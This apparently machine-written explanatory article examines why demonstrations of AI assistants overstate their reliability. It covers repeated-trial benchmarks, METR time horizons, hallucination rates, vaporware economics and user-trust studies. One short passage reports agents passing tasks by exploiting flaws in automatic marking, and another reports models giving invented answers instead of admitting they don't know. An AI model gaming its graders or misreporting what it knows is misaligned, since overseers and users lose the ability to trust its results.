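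Products also differ in how many nines they need. One may be enough for an assistant that drafts messages for its user to check. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or nine nines per flight hour. Karpathy said that the gap between demonstration and product is largest where failure has severe consequences.

A company can release a product sooner if people handle the tasks it still fails at, as Google's operators did for Duplex. Karpathy suspected that Waymo's driverless taxis also relied on remote staff more than passengers realised. "We haven't actually removed the person," he told Patel, "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them." He added that he did not know the specifics of how Waymo ran its cars.

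### Is a demonstration only meant to prove possibility?

In research, it is often unfair to judge a demonstration by its reliability, because it is only meant to prove that something is possible. If a machine does something that no machine has done before, one success is important even if it took 50 tries. Karpathy mentioned a truck from Carnegie Mellon University that drove itself on roads in 1986. It was an achievement whether or not anyone could have turned it into a product soon afterwards.

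A demonstration proves only that the machine worked at that moment, and it doesn't prove even that if a hidden person did the difficult part. *More than Machines?* observes that people also take a demonstration to mean that the machine will work anytime and anywhere. Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023), in *TECH*, describe demonstrations as proofs of concept that also shape what people expect. A company that announces a release season while showing a feature to customers encourages those expectations, and can't reasonably say later that it was only proving a possibility.

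It is also hard to tell from a successful demonstration when a product will be ready. In about 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, and it drove perfectly. He thought the product was very close, but it still took a long time. Customers without his expertise are even more likely to make this mistake when they watch an edited film.

A company that only wants to prove that a feature is possible can easily say so. It can state how many attempts it made, what it cut and who helped, and leave out the release date. A film with the caption "We tried this 40 times and it worked 9 times" would prove this just as well as a film without the caption.

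## How reliable are language-based agents when they are measured?

Current agents still often fail when researchers give them the same task repeatedly, although the best models of 2026 are much more consistent than earlier ones. Results vary so much with the choice of tasks, the number of tries and the software around the model that a single percentage means little without those details. Researchers have tested programming and office work far more thoroughly than the errands that Google, Apple and Amazon demonstrated.

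### Did reliability keep up with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues studied whether agents were becoming more reliable as they became more capable. They first released their study in February 2026, and the later conference version covers 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to simulated customers and changing their bookings or paying refunds.

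Each agent tried every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. They asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing, and used a language model to check whether the agents had broken any rules.

They used these runs to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness, for example, is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that normally solves 80% of tasks but only 60% when its tools are failing scores 0.75.

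Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many did poorly when the researchers only reworded the request. This is a serious weakness in a consumer assistant, because customers may not phrase a request the way the presenter rehearsed it.

Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. But on GAIA they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and a few of the newest were worse. Consistency also improved little, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs vary more.

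The study covers a narrow range of tasks. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. They also ran each benchmark with only one set of surrounding software, and acknowledge that another set might give quite different results.

High accuracy also limits how inconsistent an agent can be. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts could have a consistency score anywhere from 0 to 1, but one that succeeds on 95% must score at least 0.81, or (2 × 0.95 − 1)², because it has few failures to spread across its tasks. Some of consistency's lag behind capability should therefore disappear as agents approach perfect accuracy on a benchmark.

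### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced the benchmark τ-bench in 2024, along with a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k tries. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, solved fewer than half the tasks on a single try. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run it n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contains nothing but successes:

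pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs is all successes, so pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, but if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is about 17% (0.8⁸). Ten runs of one task give a very rough estimate, and the formula is useful mainly for averaging over many tasks.

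*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies the idea to newer models, giving each model 20 tries at each of 507 business tasks. The Chinese model Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but solved only 18% on all 20 tries (its pass^20). A company that filmed 20 takes could therefore show Kimi K3 succeeding at almost any of these tasks. A customer who needed the same task done every working day for four weeks would, on average, have less than a one-in-five chance of avoiding a failure.

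GPT-6 Astra was much steadier. It succeeded in 58% of single tries, and its pass^20 was 47%. If its chance of success had been 58% on every task, its pass^20 would have been almost zero, so it must have solved nearly half the tasks almost every time and usually failed at the rest. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 48%.

These results suggest reliability has started to rise faster. OpenAI's older GPT-5.2, which Rabanser and colleagues also tested, succeeded in 46% of single tries and had a pass^20 of 12%. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, success on a single try rose by about a quarter while pass^20 quadrupled. Part of that jump comes from the measure itself, because small improvements on tasks that an agent already solves nearly every time raise pass^20 sharply. If the success rate on a task rises from 95% to 99%, its pass^20 rises from 36% to 82%.

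*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) divides tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes and never. GPT-5.2 solved 44 of the 507 business tasks in all 20 tries and 77 in none. For the other 386, about three-quarters of the total, whether it succeeded on a given try depended partly on luck.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, running each task three times. On one group of tasks, 11 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best reached only 11%. The failures kept recurring rather than happening by chance, so users would gain little by asking again.

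### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues timed human experts on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, it was about 110 minutes.

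METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the time horizon is calculated. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it is 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

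A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish them much faster. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a definite right answer, so the horizon does not show that an agent can do everything an employee does in two hours. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who knew it well would probably be quicker.

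In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

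Models did worse at tasks requiring judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close on the design task, reaching "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

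The growth in time horizons is more certain than their exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times are wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Most of the human times for the largest new tasks are estimates, because few people will spend a week on a test.

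Agents can also get a good score without doing the work properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the automatic marking. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours in METR's previous set.

Equal steps on METR's scale are not equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

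### From half the time to nearly every time

METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate it in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, again counted in human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Success then falls with the length of the task in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

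success rate = 0.5^(length of task / 50% horizon).

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Solving the equation for the length of task gives the horizon at any other success rate, p:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
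| 80% | About 1/3 | 13 hours |
| 90% | About 1/7 | 6 hours |
| 99% | About 1/70 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 1/700 | 3½ minutes |

On this model, an agent that can do a week's work half the time could be trusted with only about half an hour's work if it had to succeed 99 times in 100. For the agent to do the same task 99% of the time instead of half the time, its horizon would have to grow about seventyfold, which is a little over six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 22 months. A company could therefore film a genuine success almost two years before customers had a dependable agent, even with very fast progress.

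Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data well, but said that nobody knew whether it would hold for other tasks. It fits newer figures less well. From GPT-5's 50% horizon, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14½ hours at 50% and just over an hour at 80%, a ratio of 14 to 1 instead of the predicted 3 to 1. METR later corrected the 50% figure to about 12 hours, according to Metavert, and such long horizons are very uncertain, but the 80% horizons of both systems are still well below the predictions.

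The likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, only about one task in 64 would have ended in six successes out of six.

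When hard tasks are mixed with easy ones, the agent fails some short tasks every time. That lowers its success rate on short tasks and makes the 80% horizon less than a third of the 50% horizon. The one-seventieth rule may therefore be too optimistic for an agent that handles whatever a customer asks. But a company that offers only the tasks its agent always completes could do much better than the rule predicts. Google did something like this when it launched Duplex with only restaurant bookings.

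METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If so, agents would be able to do much longer tasks dependably, but those tasks would still be shorter than the ones they complete only some of the time, by about the same proportion as now.

### How the test setup changes the score

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which the system has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. It used surrounding software adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

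The choice of setup also affects which company appears to be ahead. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the same setup but well below OpenAI's headline figure of 100%.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. The standard setup is better for comparing models, while an adapted one shows more of what a model can do with suitable tools. Companies also adapt the software in their products, so a customer might get performance closer to the higher score, but only if the product has the same setup and the same limits on time and cost.

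### What happens when a model doesn't know?

A booking assistant that can't find a restaurant's closing time should say so, because a user who is given an invented time may arrive to find the restaurant closed. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions. The firm takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calls the share it answered wrongly the "hallucination rate." The model declined to answer most of the rest.

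Leading models in autumn 2026 differed widely in how often they gave a wrong answer when they did not know the right one. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort, and Gemini 4 Argon 4%.

A low rate does not by itself make a model useful, because a model that refused every question would score zero. The rate also doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right. A factual test like this mainly measures what the model knows, whereas an assistant can look things up. But the figures show that models with similar general abilities can differ greatly in how they fail, which a successful demonstration does not show.

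### Results from real work

The best recent data on agents in daily use come from OpenAI, whose researchers hand many of their tasks to coding agents. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex programming for inference, the process of running a finished model.

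These results are much worse than METR's benchmark would suggest. Ord's model predicts that an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours will complete about 95% of three-hour tasks. Real tasks often have vague instructions, depend on what colleagues already know and lack an automatic check. OpenAI published its data in November 2026 and, according to Faisal, acknowledged that its models did less well on its employees' tasks than on the easily checked ones in METR's original set.

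Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference by calculating 80% horizons from internal data that OpenAI and Google published. Faisal gives these horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

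The size of this gap is open to dispute. Naam had to convert a general benchmark score into a time horizon because METR had not measured all the models directly. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. This matters a great deal for an 80% horizon, because even a perfect agent can't reach 80% if a quarter of short requests are impossible. Naam's figures are good evidence that benchmarks overstate what agents can do, but weaker evidence that they do so by a factor of 30 or 40.

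Researchers have much less data on consumer errands. Google, Apple and Amazon have not published comparable success rates for Gemini's telephone calls, Siri AI or Alexa+. The airline tasks in τ-bench are close to a consumer errand, but the agent there works for the airline and has direct access to its booking system. An assistant that telephones a busy restaurant has to deal with background noise and a person who may never have spoken to a machine. No one can work out its success rate from a software benchmark, since OpenAI's results show that performance on one kind of computer work is a poor guide even to performance on another.

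### How quickly results go out of date

People who doubted agents because of tests from 2024 or 2025 were often wrong by 2026. Cognition's Devin, an early coding agent, disappointed many people, but agents now finish software work that takes a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

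Even specialists have underestimated the pace of progress. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon, then about five hours, would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in March *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. By November the best models were completing tasks about a working week long, though on a different set of tasks. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose just as fast. The leading models scored under 1% when it launched in March, and eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup.

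The newest models in Rabanser and colleagues' reliability tests, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have stronger successors. GPT-6 Astra's results on business tasks suggest that consistency can improve quickly, so their finding of slow progress shouldn't be treated as a law about agents in general. A model's gains in software also may not reach a telephone assistant at once. Companies often run cheaper models in consumer products, and OpenAI's agents still did badly at some kinds of programming while excelling at other work.

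### What a checkable claim contains

"Our assistant is 95% reliable" is impossible to check. Readers would need to know which tasks the company used and how it chose them, how many times it ran each one, under what conditions, how much people helped, and what the errors cost. An invented company with a telephone booking assistant might instead write:

> In October 2026 we randomly selected 400 of that month's customer requests. We ran each five times with the version now on sale, calling staff at 40 restaurants who had agreed to take part. The assistant made the right booking in all five tries for 340 requests, in some tries for 45 and in none for 15. A person stepped in on 70 of the 2,000 calls, and we counted those as failures. Twelve calls ended with a booking for the wrong time.

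Anyone can calculate from this that pass^5 was 85%, and another team could repeat the test. Choosing the requests at random matters as much as the number of tries, because the company could otherwise have left out requests involving large parties or awkward allergies. Restaurants that volunteer for a test may be more patient than others, but the company discloses that these restaurants volunteered, so readers can allow for that.

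The company should also decide what counts as success before it runs the test. *Claw-Eval* (2026) scores each run and passes it if the score is above a threshold. Small changes to the threshold hardly affected its ranking of agents, but large ones changed it noticeably. A booking company could raise its success rate by counting any table within an hour of the requested time as a success.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results in advance and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. It also calls for reporting how often errors occur, how severe they are and how long the agent takes to recover. The harm from the twelve wrong bookings above, for example, could range from a ten-minute wait to a ruined wedding dinner.

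The best-known figures for consumer assistants, Walker's estimate for the personal Siri and Google's 99% for Duplex, fall well short of this standard.

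## Why do companies announce early, and why do audiences believe them?

An early announcement can help a company even if the product arrives late. It can persuade customers to wait instead of buying from a rival, and it gives other companies time to adapt their apps. Many companies also expect to finish sooner than they do. Audiences tend to assume that if a system does one difficult thing well, it can do similar things, which is usually true of people but often false of software.

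### How an announcement can decide which product wins

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, gave the classic economic account of early product announcements. Their model covers products that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones, such as telephones or operating systems. New buyers keep arriving, and each chooses between an established product and a newer one. The established product's existing owners, its installed base, give it an advantage that grows until the newer one goes on sale.

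An early announcement can change which product people buy, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 5,000 people a month buy a home assistant. The old one is worth $50 to a buyer, and a better new one, due in six months, is worth $70. Each is worth another dollar for every 1,000 people who own it, because more owners attract more apps. If nobody hears about the new assistant beforehand, 30,000 people will own the old one by launch day, making it worth $80. The new one will have no owners and be worth only $70, so buyers will keep choosing the worse product.

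Now suppose the maker announces the new assistant after three months, and everyone who would have bought the old one in the next three months waits. On launch day the old assistant has only 15,000 owners and is worth $65. The new one is worth $70 to its first buyer and $85 once the people who waited have bought it. The announcement alone has led buyers to choose the new assistant instead of the old one.

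In this example, waiting makes sense only for buyers who expect many others to wait too. A widely seen demonstration can help the new assistant succeed by leading buyers to expect this. It can also hurt owners of the old assistant, which fewer developers then support, and a rival company, which loses three months of sales even if the new assistant never arrives.

The model fits operating systems better than assistants, because someone who asks Siri about a flight gains little from other people using Siri. Apple also had a more direct reason to promote its new features, which was to sell the iPhone 16.

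### When does it pay to exaggerate?

Farrell and Saloner assumed that companies and buyers had the same information, so companies could not deceive buyers. Stephan Levy's essay *Vaporware* drops that assumption, and customers do not know when a company's upgrade will be ready. A company that can release the upgrade fairly soon announces the true date, but one that needs longer has a reason to announce a false date, because it takes sales from its competitor if customers believe the announcement.

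Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in an article also called *Vaporware*, treat announcements as "cheap talk", meaning claims that cost nothing to make. Customers can still learn something about a product from such claims if the company has a reputation to protect. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* considers rivals as well as customers. An established company may try to keep a competitor out of a new market by exaggerating its plans, but neither company knows for certain how large that market is. The announcement may therefore also encourage the competitor by showing that another company thinks the market is worth entering.

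Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) compared this kind of theory with data on 123 important software products that companies had announced before release between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 47% were more than three months late. They developed a model in which companies use vaporware deliberately to discourage rivals, and concluded that the data were consistent with some companies doing so. The figures are good evidence that lateness was common, but weaker evidence about companies' motives.

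Naming an unrealistically early launch date can also be expensive. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that missed the launch dates of new products and found that announcing the delay reduced a company's market value by an average of 5.25%. A manager who expected that loss would have good reason to name a later date or not to name one.

### Conferences, developers and useful notice

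Apple and Google each hold a developer conference at about the same time every year. A team whose assistant is not ready by then must either show unfinished software or wait another year for the same audience. Outside developers also need notice because they have to connect their apps to Siri. If Apple kept a feature secret until release, it would work with hardly any of those apps on the first day.

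These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them consists of individual cases. They also explain only part of Apple's behaviour. A conference date and the need to recruit developers are good reasons to show the personal Siri at WWDC in June 2024, but not to advertise it to the public on television.

Early announcements benefit people outside the company. Someone about to replace a phone can wait for a model that will support the new feature. The public can also object before a product spreads. Six months before Duplex launched, critics got Google to promise that the software would identify itself. Both benefits depend on the announcement being accurate. *Software Preannouncements and Their Impact on Customers' Perceptions and Vendor Reputation* (Hoxmeier, 2000) describes the difficulty as balancing the need to inform the market against the harm from unfulfilled promises.

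### Why honest forecasts are too early

The planning fallacy arises because people usually forecast by listing the steps of the project in front of them and estimating how long each will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view. The outside view starts from how long similar projects took. It is usually more accurate because those times include delays from problems nobody foresaw, which a list of steps leaves out.

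A software manager in the mid-1990s who felt sure of a date should have started with Bayus and colleagues' figure, an almost even chance of missing it by more than three months, and then looked for reasons why this project was different.

The way a company picks features to present can also make delays more likely, even if its teams' forecasts are right on average. Suppose six teams forecast when their features will be ready, and the company presents the two with the earliest dates. It will tend to pick teams that were too optimistic, so those features will probably be late.

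Experiments and project records support the general idea that people underestimate how long projects will take, known as the planning fallacy. For particular assistants, the evidence is testimony from people with a stake in the story, such as Federighi, who said Apple had expected to make Siri reliable in time.

### Do investors reward AI announcements?

Apple's experience in June 2024 suggests that announcing AI plans can raise a company's share price. Asia Business Daily's *Siri, Who Cried and Laughed at Apple AI?* reports that Apple's shares had lagged behind its rivals', partly because the company was late to reveal an AI strategy. After Apple presented its plans that month, the shares passed $200 for the first time, and on 13 June Apple overtook Microsoft as the world's most valuable company.

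Economists check such stories with event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return they would otherwise expect. For example, if a share usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%, and it gains 3% on a day when the market gains 1%, its abnormal return is 1.8%. *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* (Terada, 2025) found positive abnormal returns for Apple when it brought OpenAI's technology to the iPhone, and for Microsoft when it added the technology to its Bing search engine. The release of ChatGPT had no significant effect on any of the five large technology companies in the study. But Apple announced its partnership with OpenAI at the same event as the personal Siri, so the rise in its shares doesn't show whether investors liked the partnership or the new Siri.

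*Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 526 AI announcements that large European companies made between 2015 and 2024. Share prices fell by an average of 0.176% over three days, or €88 million for a company worth €50 billion. They fell less when the company named a specific AI technology or worked with AI specialists. Preliminary results in *How Does the Stock Market View Firms' AI-Related Initiatives?* (Park, 2025) suggest that the response also depends on timing and competition. These findings give little support to the common belief that investors reward any mention of AI, though executives may still act on it.

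Releases of new models seem to have had a clearer effect on share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by leading developers. The shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by about 1.1% over the three trading days around a release. In *OpenAI's technological announcements*, Chou, Chen and He found that AI shares in Taiwan did better than those of matched companies around OpenAI's announcements. However, these gains are for whole groups of companies, so they do not show that a company profits from presenting an assistant it can't yet deliver.

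*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares how markets reacted to two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3. Markets reacted to R1 only after the first analyses and usage figures appeared, but to K3 almost at once. Substantial unrelated news broke during both periods, so it is hard to know how much of either reaction the models caused.

Older research gives a mixed picture of how well investors judge promises. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that investors rewarded announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, and ignored bluffs. But investors' reactions to 208 early announcements of new vehicles between 2001 and 2014 correctly predicted how the product would perform only 48% to 55% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would, according to Michigan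 State University's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017). Both results could be right, because investors may be able to tell that a company is committed to a product without knowing whether it will be any good.

An announcement may also put pressure on competitors. Early results in *Product Innovation, Market Sentiment, and Resource Allocation*, by Dou, Stein and Gomez Cram, show a company's shares drifting upwards for about 30 days after product launches and announcements, while its competitors' shares fall sharply. This gives competitors a reason to announce something of their own, even if it isn't ready.

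### What people infer from one success

Someone who watches an assistant handle one request has to guess how it would handle others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make such guesses, using 16,347 questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and reasoning puzzles. Online participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 examples of how people did this.

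For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They generalised mainly between questions that seemed related, such as chemistry and metabolism. So people who heard Duplex book a haircut probably did not assume it could do unrelated tasks, such as their taxes, but they may well have assumed it could book any haircut.

Failures affected people more than successes did. The researchers trained a program to predict when people would revise their estimates, and it gave an average probability of a revision of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A company that edits the failures out of a film therefore removes the evidence viewers would have found most informative.

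People who saw a model do one task often guessed wrong about how it would do on a related one. Participants who saw Llama 2 solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. A more capable model can also give its users wrong answers more often. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can solve any arithmetic problem but nothing else, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get no errors. If the user then trusts the second model with equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

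Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with eight real models by comparing each model's results with their program's estimates of what people would expect. GPT-4 matched expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. It came last when users would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure of its answer, but the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence that more capable models mislead people more, and all eight models are now old.

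Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) proposed in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect AI to struggle with the tasks that humans find hard. They gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems, and its results were unrelated to how many people failed each one. Yet 911 participants expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. Participants also gained more confidence in it when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one, and lost more when it failed an easy problem than a hard one. This helps explain why demonstrating a feat that looks difficult is so persuasive to audiences.

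Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, only partly confirmed this. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people bid almost as much after errors on simple diagrams (23 cents) as after errors on complex ones (25 cents), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

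The bids also show that people do not always expect too much. If participants bid what they expected to win, a bid of 27 cents means they expected to succeed 54% of the time, although they had just watched the tool succeed nine times out of ten. They may have been cautious partly because they had to write the instructions themselves. Unlike the audience of a recorded demonstration, they also saw every failure and a summary of the results.

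Using a product only partly corrects a false impression of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six language models after reading a page that described it accurately or as better or worse than it was. Before using the model, people who read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who read the unflattering one. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but remained, although the description had made no measurable difference to the quality of the work. Ratings fell most where the page had exaggerated most. The experiment covered a single session, so it does not show whether the remaining gap would last for months.

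### Why a fluent voice is persuasive

People tend to think a program understands because it uses language as a person would. This is the ELIZA effect, named after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned the sentence into a question. If a user wrote that their job made them unhappy, it might ask why the job made them unhappy. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

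In people, fluency is a useful clue to competence. A receptionist who can discuss a booking smoothly can almost certainly write down the right date. In software, different components may handle the conversation and the booking, and one can be much better than the other. Duplex's "hmm"s made it sound thoughtful but didn't show that it would book the right table.

Weizenbaum's story is an anecdote, but experiments support the general idea. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which people expected human-like interfaces to be better than machine-like ones at tasks suited to human intelligence. It also cites a finding that a voice makes people think of an assistant as a specialist rather than a generalist, which complicates the idea for telephone assistants and smart speakers.

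Dreyfuss and Raux tested the effect of presenting an AI as human-like. Participants made 60 choices between giving a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best strategy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. Half the participants dealt with an AI that had a name and seemed to type its answers, and the other half dealt with a "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% of the second.

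This is the best evidence here that a human-like manner can cause misplaced trust. But each group had fewer than 60 people, the researchers changed several features at once, and the AI did not speak. How much a natural voice adds to the effect of a staged demonstration is still unknown.

### Do the people who build a technology doubt it more?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed the idea of a "certainty trough" from his research on nuclear missile accuracy. The curve relates people's uncertainty about a technology to their distance from its development. The builders are fairly uncertain because they have seen it fail. Managers, promoters and committed users are the least uncertain because they rely on the builders' results without seeing how the builders got them. People who distrust the organisations involved or prefer a competing technology are the most uncertain. In *The Certainty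 Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998), he argues against the expectation that confidence simply increases with closeness. Collins and Pinch's phrase "distance lends enchantment" describes only the first part of the curve, from the builders to the promoters.

Walker's complaint about Apple's marketing department and the former Amazon employees' accounts of overconfident executives both fit this pattern. But these insiders spoke later, when they had reason to stress their own doubts, and nobody surveyed either company's staff at the time of the demonstration.

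The trough is compatible with the planning fallacy, which makes builders too confident, because the two concern different judgments. An engineer may know that an assistant fails too often today and still wrongly think that six more months will fix it.

Builders are not always the best judges of how well their work performs. Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and found that they were sometimes less able than users to identify faults in their own models. She also found it hard to separate makers from users, because people at several sites contributed to each model. The same difficulty arises with an assistant that combines one company's language model with another's apps, where the team that builds the model may never see a booking fail.

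## What have courts and regulators said about such claims?

American regulators have brought cases against companies and founders accused of calling a service automated when people did most of the work. Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle claims that it had sold iPhones by advertising Siri features nobody could use yet. Buyers have had less success when an assistant existed but often failed. Judges dismissed such a suit over the original Siri, in the only court ruling among these cases on whether demonstrations of an assistant misled customers. Most of the other cases ended in settlements that did not decide the facts.

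### Forecasts, facts and sales talk

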